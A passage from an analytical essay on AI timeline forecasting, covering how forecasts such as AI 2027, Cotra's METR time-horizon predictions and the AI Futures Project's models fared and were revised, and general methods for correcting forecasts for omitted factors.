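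When the group graded the scenario again in the middle of 2026, the pace had risen to 70–90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. Even at the higher figure, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. But its authors wrote it as one concrete path, and some of them expected the main events to come later, so the earlier 65% figure overstates how wrong their forecasts were.

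### Forecasts for 2026

The record for 2026 looks more like 2021 than 2025. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third in the AI Digest's survey, forecast that AI agents would reach a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of staying below about 40 hours. The best model then stood at about five hours. On 20 February METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which it lowered to about 12 in early March after fixing a bug. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

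METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. But of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once.

Cotra traced the error to her choice of trend. All the versions below start from five hours in January.

| Period used to measure the trend | Time for the horizon to double | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
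|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had started from the long trend and raised it a little for the recent speed-up. She now thinks she should have used the latest year's growth. That would have worked better this time, but it is risky as a general rule because one year's growth is noisier than seven years'. The long trend failed because the growth rate had changed. A forecaster who sees an apparent change has to decide whether it will last, and Cotra gave too much weight to the possibility that it wouldn't.

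Panels of forecasters made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys several hundred AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

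Cotra also chose ten concrete milestones for the year, five that she considered roughly 80% likely and five roughly 20% likely. She scored them as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a strong player at a newer game: not yet |
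| Making games | Make a simple two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not yet |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality short film: not yet |
| Organising events | Plan a child's party: unclear | Plan a wedding: far off |

She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. By then AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Progress on event planning and video was roughly on schedule. Several people whose judgement she respects had told her the predictions were too bullish when she made them. She warns that she picked tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work.

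Surveys at Anthropic also suggest fast progress. Staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later, in April 2026, their average estimate was 4 times. Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate the gain, but that this could explain the rise only if their bias had also grown a lot. He assumes the gain doubles every five months, which is slower than the estimates imply, partly because other researchers he respects think it is growing more slowly.

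### When the rules decide the grade

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

Even if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, the official answer for 2027 would still be no. The question depends on acceptance by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, and 40% for 2030. Other panellists' low figures may partly reflect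 the same rule. Reading them purely as judgements about AI would then overstate the panel's pessimism, though scoring only the official outcome would miss whatever pessimism there was.

### Self-driving cars and human-level AI

Older AI forecasts mostly failed in the opposite direction, by predicting progress too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

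In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Like the cultured-meat companies, Zimmer had an incentive to impress investors with optimistic forecasts.

The institute's experts may be repeating this mistake in a milder form. Their median forecast for 2027 is 7.3% of trips, which requires the share to triple every year, while Mayland's forecast of 2.2% requires it only to double. He thinks the experts paid too little attention to factories, regulators and the need to expand city by city, and that AI capability is growing faster than people can put it to use.

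The direction of the error therefore seems to depend partly on what people are forecasting. Since 2021, forecasts have more often been too slow for test scores and mathematics, and too fast for self-driving cars, public concern and, in *AI 2027*, the help that AI gives to researchers. Revenue forecasts were also too low, even though revenue measures how people use AI rather than what it can do. The need for factories and permits may matter more than that distinction, since paying for an online program requires no new factories and few permits. Kott and Perconti's graders found a similar split in military forecasts, giving better scores to those about information technology than to those about physical machines.

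Forecasts of full automation are the hardest to judge. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast can be proven wrong only if its predicted date has passed, which shows that it was too early. Simon's forecast has been proven wrong and Cotra's has not, but this would be true whether or not forecasters were biased.

Revised forecasts are the only other evidence, and the revisions have gone in both directions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In Japan's technology surveys, by contrast, experts who reassessed the same topics after five years gave dates that were 6.3 years later on average than their earlier ones. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, when progress fell short of its scenario, and slightly earlier again in 2026. In the Forecasting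 Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work was 2050.

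## How AI timeline models treat the factors they leave out

For each milestone, the AI Futures Project publishes a model median alongside its members' own all-things-considered forecasts, with reasons for any difference. Most forecasters publish a single date, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from calculation and how much from judgement about what the calculation left out. The project has published both kinds of forecast repeatedly since 2025, so its record shows how a few well-informed forecasters handle omitted factors and whether they move the date earlier or later.

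### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model starts from METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecaster extends the trend and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo guessed that it would need to complete tasks that take a skilled person three years, with 80% reliability. The model converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute and simulates how long the leading AI company would take to reach that amount.

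The simulation departs from a simple extrapolation in three ways. Computing power and staff may grow more slowly as chips, money and recruits run short, which delays the date. AI systems that help with research bring it forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also come faster than the one before, because on a plain exponential trend AI would never manage tasks of every length. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

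The authors run the simulation many times, drawing each parameter from a range, and take the median of the resulting dates. Data supports only some of the ranges and the rest are guesses, so each author uses their own ranges.

After the Automated Coder, the simulation's next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste. It is followed by superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

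The authors acknowledge several omissions:

| What the model lacks | Effect its authors expect | Stage it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as a separate input | Somewhat slower | Before the Automated Coder |
| Automated hardware research and chip production | Faster | After the Automated Coder |
| Growth from automating the wider economy | Faster | After the Automated Coder |
| A shift to research that needs fewer experiments | Faster | After the Automated Coder |
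| Unknown limitations and mistakes | Slower | Both |

Data appears in the model only through the assumption that it improves in proportion to algorithms. Automated hardware research barely affects the first milestone because chips take much longer to design and manufacture than software takes to develop.

### Three forecasters, three adjustments

Eli Lifland set his own forecasts later than the output of both of his models. The model the group published with *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a Superhuman Coder, a more demanding version of the Automated Coder, and his own median was 2030. With his parameters, the new model gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder, and his all-things-considered median was mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from the new model's 2062 to 2085.

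He gave two main reasons, data and unknown mistakes in the model. He thinks data could slow progress either more or less than the model assumes, but guesses more, at least where companies can't fully rely on AI-generated training data. He allowed for unknown mistakes because he had pushed the earlier model's date later on instinct and was glad he had. He wanted a smaller allowance this time because the group had tested the new model better.

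In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the range on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050. His intuition was that full coding automation was less than five years away, but he expected the recent speed-up in time horizons to fade, because companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly once it made up most of their training computation. The wider range matches his 2023 argument that unknown unknowns should add probability to both early and late dates.

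He wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines and expected to revise his forecast in that direction within a few months. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier already has a reason to move it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists what each forecaster thought the model was missing. Most of the specific factors named by Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecasts in August 2026, would make the forecast date earlier. AI's research taste seemed closer to human level than the group had assumed, the model's spending figures were out of date and too low, and there were rumours of unused gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. However, he also thought that coding might stall if AI systems' honesty and reliability improved more slowly than their technical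 skill.

Halstead could name several factors that would speed up progress, but he still moved the forecast later, mainly because of "unknown unknowns" and a feeling that the model was too confident. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. Under the formula for a stall, a forecaster would get about the same result by adding an 11–14% chance that something unspecified blocks the technology until long after 2035.

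Nobody in the group explained why unknown mistakes in a model should usually make its forecasts too early. Halstead came closest when he discussed the later stage. He argued that real AI research has many more steps and interacting parts than a set of equations, and that some of those steps must wait for others. Construction plans run late for the same reason. This argument applies to a model that simulates research step by step, but much less to the METR trend at the model's core, which already includes the delays of the years it covers.

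### Faster progress after coding is automated

For the stage after the Automated Coder, the same forecasters adjusted towards faster progress instead. Lifland raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He still thought unknown mistakes would tend to make the model's progress too fast, but he judged that automated chip production and wider economic growth mattered more. Kokotajlo also put more probability on a faster transition.

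According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead adjusted the simulated runs directly. He capped each run's transition from Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. The cap was equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited, and he shortened any transition that exceeded it. This stands in for the missing hardware feedback, which would make very long transitions unlikely. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that can't happen in parallel.

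In the same update, the group added a factor that slows progress and that it had overlooked. A better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new AI system with it, and training takes time. Including this delay made the fastest transitions less likely.

Very little evidence supports any of these numbers, because nobody has observed this stage. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less for this stage than for the date of the Automated Coder, "and I don't trust it that much when it comes to timelines either".

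### Five years from four corrections

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model corrected errors the group had found in its *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's median parameters, the version of the earlier model that extended time horizons predicted a Superhuman Coder in January 2027 if doublings kept getting faster, and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model predicted December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates.

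| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computation for experiments as a separate limit on research | 1 year |

One cause of the two-year change was that the earlier model left out diminishing returns. It assumed that permanently doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate at which algorithms improve, whereas each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The authors hadn't noticed this assumption. Another cause was that the model overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research. Half of this overestimate came from a bug and half from an optimistic method of interpolating between the present and full automation.

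All four corrections to the *AI 2027* model moved its forecast date later. Two added decelerating factors that the model had omitted, diminishing returns and scarce computation for experiments, and the other two changed things it already contained. The model's hidden errors therefore mostly made its forecast too early, as in a project plan more than a trend line. Lifland's instinctive adjustment also moved the date later, but by less than the corrections did.

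The corrected model is also a forecast, so its agreement with his instinct shows only that two judgements by much the same people point in the same direction. It does not establish when coding will be automated.

### The argument with titotal

In June 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the earlier model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, mainly for having elaborate dynamics with very little data behind them.

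One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 months, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen seconds, so the current horizon, which METR measures, hardly affects the date. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly and that the forecasters sometimes used their own judgement where they could have fitted a curve to data.

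The authors replied that leaving a factor out is also an assumption. Omitting a term for AI's help with research means assuming that the help has no effect, and using a plain exponential means assuming that AI will never handle coding tasks of every length. In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo added that anyone who prefers the exponential needs a different account of what a time horizon means.

They are right that zero is a guess too, and probably a bad one when the direction of a factor is known. But that doesn't settle how large the term should be. A guess in the right direction beats zero only if it is less than twice the true size. If AI's help will bring a date forward by one year, a model that brings it forward by three is further off than a model that leaves that help out. Nagy and colleagues had a similar problem when adding a second variable made their cost forecasts worse.

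The group's revisions support both sides. In December 2025 the authors decided they had greatly overestimated AI's help with research, as titotal's criticism would suggest. By November 2026 they thought the new, smaller estimate had been far too low.

### Earlier again in 2026

The table shows the authors' median dates for an Automated Coder after their adjustments.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
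|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first change, though it puts Lifland's starting point at early 2032 rather than the middle of that year. Newly tested AI systems stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about half a year at his new rate. Both revisions changed the values of parameters already in the model.

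In November the forecasts moved much more sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to staff and internal data. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises METR's finding that scores on an internal index combining many tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, and called this highly uncertain.

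If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses the same figure and reports that it was unexpected under their model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In August, Kokotajlo had also made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's because several methods agreed. In hindsight, it would have been better to widen it, as he had in December.

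The AI Futures Model included a term for AI speeding up AI research, but the term was too small, as was Cotra's earlier estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress.

Based on several calculations, the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a system must also be able to do all of an Automated Coder's work.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
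|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July–September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed gained per point on a capability index | July–December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

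The February 2027 date deserves less weight than its origin in the full model might suggest. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect in November 2026 matched the estimate. This is a valid way to update if the model's equations are right and only the parameters are uncertain. But the model had given this outcome a probability below 4%, so the equations may be wrong too, and the remaining runs have the most unusual parameters. When the forecasters also required a match with a weaker effect in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

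Critics dispute how much of the speed-up came from AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the calculation leaves out the computation Anthropic devotes to experiments. METR found that faster growth in training computation couldn't explain the change, although it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. METR did not rule out faster growth in experimental computation. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computation. He calculates that doubling the growth in experimental computation would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI.

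Tadepalli also doubts staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In an informal poll in October 2026, Anthropic employees reported that AI made them 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team to keep using the newest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts this answer into a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by only 10–12%.

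Multiplying that by the effect of extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is below METR's main interval but inside the wider range. Experimental computation could therefore explain a good part of the speed-up but probably not all of it, and Tadepalli expects AI's contribution to be somewhat larger than the OpenAI answers imply. The cause matters for the forecast because AI's help should grow as AI improves, whereas a company can keep increasing its experiments only while it can get more chips.

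Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on AI's work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may mean that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. A constant gap would delay the Automated Coder by a fixed number of doublings, about five for a factor of 33. Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would also make horizons on real work double more slowly.

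In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting a failure to update earlier. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines three times in 2026, each time towards earlier dates. A forecaster who adjusts fully to each piece of news should move in both directions, but three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so they aren't strong evidence of slow updating.

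These revisions don't show whether the adjustments were good. As of November nobody had announced an Automated Coder, so Lifland's median of mid-2032 could still be right. If the November forecast is right, his adjustment for unknown mistakes added more than a year of error to a forecast that was already too late. The uncorrected *AI 2027* model would then have been closer than its more careful successor. It left out diminishing returns and scarce experiments, which biased its forecast early, but another mistake in the opposite direction may have offset this. When a model has errors in both directions, fixing only those in one direction can make its forecast worse.

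### Other ways to handle a missing factor

Forecasters can also leave out a factor openly by stating the forecast as conditional. The AI Futures Project began doing this in August 2026, after noticing that its forecasters had been answering different questions. Its documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts are now conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible.

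Leaving out the chance of a pause makes the forecasts easier to compare and criticise, but a reader who wants the likely date in the real world has to add it back. Halstead's August forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder has a median of January 2029. If there is a 20% chance that a long pause starts before then, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of his original distribution. He gave a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030, so the new median falls some time in 2030, more than a year later than the published one.

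Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, left factors out on purpose in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He was worried that the larger model depends too much on whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, since changing that parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons. In it, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human effort. The model assumes that the share never reaches 100% and that AI's research taste never becomes superhuman.

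Kwa deliberately made these assumptions conservative. His median for 99% automation is 2032, and including the accelerating factors he left out would make it earlier. Knowing the direction of that error makes the forecast more useful than a best guess that could be too early or too late. But 2032 isn't a latest possible date, and the model also leaves out events that could delay automation, such as a war or a ban.

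Epoch AI's GATE model includes some of what the AI Futures Model lacks. It links AI to the whole economy, so automation raises output and investors can spend some of the gains on more chips and better software. Like Davidson's model, it estimates how much effective compute AI needs to go from automating a fifth of tasks to automating all of them. Epoch AI presents the results as scenarios that follow from a set of assumptions, not as forecasts. But the AI Futures Project's survey of methods reports that GATE "predicts AGI in 2034" with its median parameters. People also began to use the International Energy Agency's scenarios as forecasts.

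A forecaster can also combine several methods, in the hope that one covers what another leaves out. In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. The coding method tracks the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of one means no help. Kokotajlo assumed that AI currently doubles coding speed, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full model gives a similar date.

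Each author then weighted the three methods, giving coding speed the most weight. The methods produced almost the same date, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason for more confidence because he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results. But all three feed into one simulation, with the same assumptions about growth in chips and staff, so they all leave out any factor the simulation omits. The authors also conceded that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple version's results before setting his own parameters.

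Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with *AI 2027*, a check that depends less on the equations. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his median one month earlier as a result.

### The number in the headline

Despite this care with medians and adjustments, the date most people remembered was 2027. It was in the scenario's title, and one version of the group's model gave that year for a Superhuman Coder. But at publication Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By November 2025, confusion about the date had led Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues to add a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most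 likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year normally comes before the median.

Readers who had taken 2027 as the median saw the December 2025 update as a retreat. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that in January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2034. His median for an Automated Coder at that time was late 2029, so 2034 probably belongs to a later milestone such as superintelligence. Voss's article appeared in October, two months after Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder median to November 2027.

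A month later the press reported the opposite. The headline on 凤凰网 said that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his mind and that a super AI researcher might come next year. The article mentions the condition that nobody substantially slows development, but the headline doesn't. The group also left the condition out of its own title, which said the intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 "after all". In the same post, the group urged AI companies to pause, so it was hoping that the condition would not hold.

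## Ways to correct a forecast for a known omission

A forecaster who knows that a model omits a factor can add it if there is enough data. Otherwise, the forecaster can shift the predicted dates, widen the range, model the gap between the model's predictions and actual outcomes, or combine its forecast with another. These corrections affect the median very differently.

Suppose a model gives a lognormal distribution for the time until a technology arrives, so the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median is five years, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, here called the spread, is 0.6. The forecaster could multiply every waiting time by 1.3, raise the spread to 0.9, or, in case the model is wrong, give 20% weight to a fallback forecast with a median of 20 years and a spread of 1.

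| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Arrival within 2 years | Arrival after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.3 years | 5.0 years | 10.8 years | 6% | 1% |
| Every date multiplied by 1.3 | 3.0 years | 6.5 years | 14.0 years | 2% | 3% |
| Spread raised to 0.9 | 1.6 years | 5.0 years | 15.8 years | 15% | 6% |
| 20% weight on the fallback | 2.5 years | 5.8 years | 21.6 years | 5% | 11% |

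Multiplying the dates moves the median most. Mixing in the fallback moves it by less than a year but doubles the 90th percentile. Raising the spread doesn't move the median at all, but it makes a very early arrival more than twice as likely, which is a mistake if the forecaster knows that the omitted factor slows progress.

### Adding the usual overrun

Reference class forecasting corrects a new forecast by the typical error in forecasts for similar finished projects. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The British government made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists the percentages that officials should add to their estimates if they have no better evidence.

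| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and software development | 54% | 200% |

The uplifts are starting values, based on the average overruns that the consultancy Mott MacDonald found in past projects. Officials may reduce them as they deal with the causes of overruns. HM Treasury's example is a specialist hospital that planners expect to take 28 months. Adding a 39% uplift gives about 39 months. Each known cause accounts for a share of this uplift, such as 22% for an inadequate business case and 5% for poor contractors. If the planners have fully dealt with four of the smaller causes and 40% of the business-case problem, they remove about 24% of the uplift, and the estimate falls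 to about 36 months.

A general allowance covers risks nobody has identified yet, so it should shrink when someone identifies one and deals with it, to avoid counting that risk twice. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a £100 million project with a 66% uplift as its general allowance, for which planners identify a specific risk that would cost £30 million. They spend £10 million to prevent it and cut the general allowance from £66 million to £36 million. It makes sense to apply the same rule to timeline models, so a forecaster who adds a missing factor to the model should also reduce any general allowance for missing factors.

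Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, evaluated the British rule. Cost overruns averaged 38% in 50 public projects from before the rule and 5% in 39 large transport projects approved after it. Of the later projects, 62% kept within budget, compared with the planners' target of 50%. In the United States, which didn't use the method, 53% of 68 projects kept within budget, compared with a target of 70%.

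The comparison has weaknesses. A bigger budget is easier to keep to, and projects may spend spare money because it is there. The earlier projects covered many kinds of public procurement and the later ones only transport, and Park's data left out cancelled projects. As in Buehler's experiment with students' deadlines, the uplift removed most of the bias but little of the scatter, and errors still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The transport department applies the method only to costs, so Park's results are only indirect evidence about forecasts of dates.

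A forecaster also has to decide which average to add. Oxford Global Projects (2020) collected data on schedule overruns from around the world in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*.

| Type of project | Number | Mean overrun | Median overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17% | 4% | 40% |
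| Buildings | 112 | 32% | 5% | 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |

The median IT project finished on time, but the mean overrun was 28%. An accurate median forecast for an IT project therefore needs no correction, while a date with an 80% chance of being met requires adding 58% to the schedule. Adding the mean overrun to a median forecast makes it too late whenever a few extreme projects dominate the mean. For these projects, the omitted factors increase the largest overruns much more than they change the median.

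Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results for the method. It made no difference to the accuracy of estimates for a large Danish project. Icelandic road planners had little reason to adopt it because their forecasts were already good. Among hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects and some good ones. Sponsors may quote a lower initial figure if they know somebody will raise it later.

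The method also depends on finding a suitable class of past projects. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough, but says the method beats others only if the projects are similar and large enough. No one has built a fusion power plant, so researchers cited by Cantarelli and colleagues suggest using other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

AI forecasters also have difficulty choosing a reference class, and their choice determines whether the correction makes the forecast date earlier or later. In 2025, progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, which suggests multiplying that forecast's waiting times by about 1.5. In 2026, Cotra's milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, which suggests multiplying her waiting times by 0.7 or 0.8. A reference class of construction projects would give a multiplier above 1, and a class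 of extrapolated cost trends would give a multiplier close to 1.

### Giving model ranges less confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has often corrected climate models' forecasts by widening their uncertainty. In its 2013 report, it took the range that covered 90% of the models' results for future temperature and called it only "likely", a term it uses for a probability of at least 66%. The models share some assumptions and omissions, so the range of their results understates the uncertainty.

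Lowering the confidence level of a forecast range from 90% to 66% keeps its end points and median the same but raises the stated probability that the truth lies outside it. If the errors follow a bell curve, this amounts to making the standard deviation about 1.7 times as large.

Widening a forecast's range makes sense when nobody knows which way an omission biases it. Once there is evidence of the direction, a forecaster can shift the range instead. By 2021, several new climate models simulated faster warming than observations supported. The IPCC combined the models with observed warming and other evidence, which gave a lower and narrower range for future temperature than the models alone.

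Widening the range around a biased median leaves the bias in place, though forecasters often need wider ranges too. The specialists who underestimated the fall in wind costs, and the experts whose energy forecasts Meng and colleagues checked, gave ranges that missed the actual cost too often.

### Modelling the gap

Statisticians who work with computer simulations often treat the omission as a quantity to estimate. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a term for what is now called model discrepancy, the difference between what a model would predict with the right inputs and what actually happens. An observation is then

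observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error,

where x is the condition of the experiment (or the date, in a forecast), θ is the set of numbers the analyst is trying to estimate, and δ(x) is the discrepancy. Most analysts leave δ out, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of slides for a talk by O'Hagan (2015), includes the example of an object placed in hot surroundings that are themselves cooling. The object warms up, reaches a peak temperature after 2.24 units of time, and cools again. The analyst's model has the right general shape but the wrong formula for cooling. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 observations from different periods to estimate when the peak would come.

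| Period of the observations | Predicted time of the peak | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 | 0.04 |

The model fitted the observations, but even when these ended just before the peak, it predicted the peak more than 60% too late, with an uncertainty range that all but excluded the true date.

More data doesn't correct a forecast for an omitted factor. In O'Hagan's second example, a machine turns effort into work at a rate of 0.65 at low effort, and friction takes a growing share as effort increases. An analyst who ignores friction and fits a straight line estimates a rate of 0.56 from 11 observations at efforts up to 4, and 0.57 from 91 observations. The standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.012, so the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong estimate. With unlimited data, the line predicts 13% too much work at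 an effort of 6 and 74% too much at an effort of 20.

Adding a discrepancy term, δ, solves only part of the problem. O'Hagan let δ be any smooth curve that was as likely to be above zero as below it. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate, but the estimated rate still differed from the true value of 0.65, and predictions beyond that range stayed poor however many observations he added. For any proposed rate, some curve δ exactly accounts for the remaining difference, so the data can't separate the rate from δ.

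The estimates improved when O'Hagan built knowledge about friction into the model, specifying that the gap is zero at zero effort and becomes increasingly negative as effort rises. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) concludes that only realistic assumptions about the gap recover the true values. Predictions far outside the data require even better knowledge, because the analyst must know how the gap behaves there too. When there are too few observations to estimate the gap, the *Discussion* for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, recommends asking experts what they believe about it.

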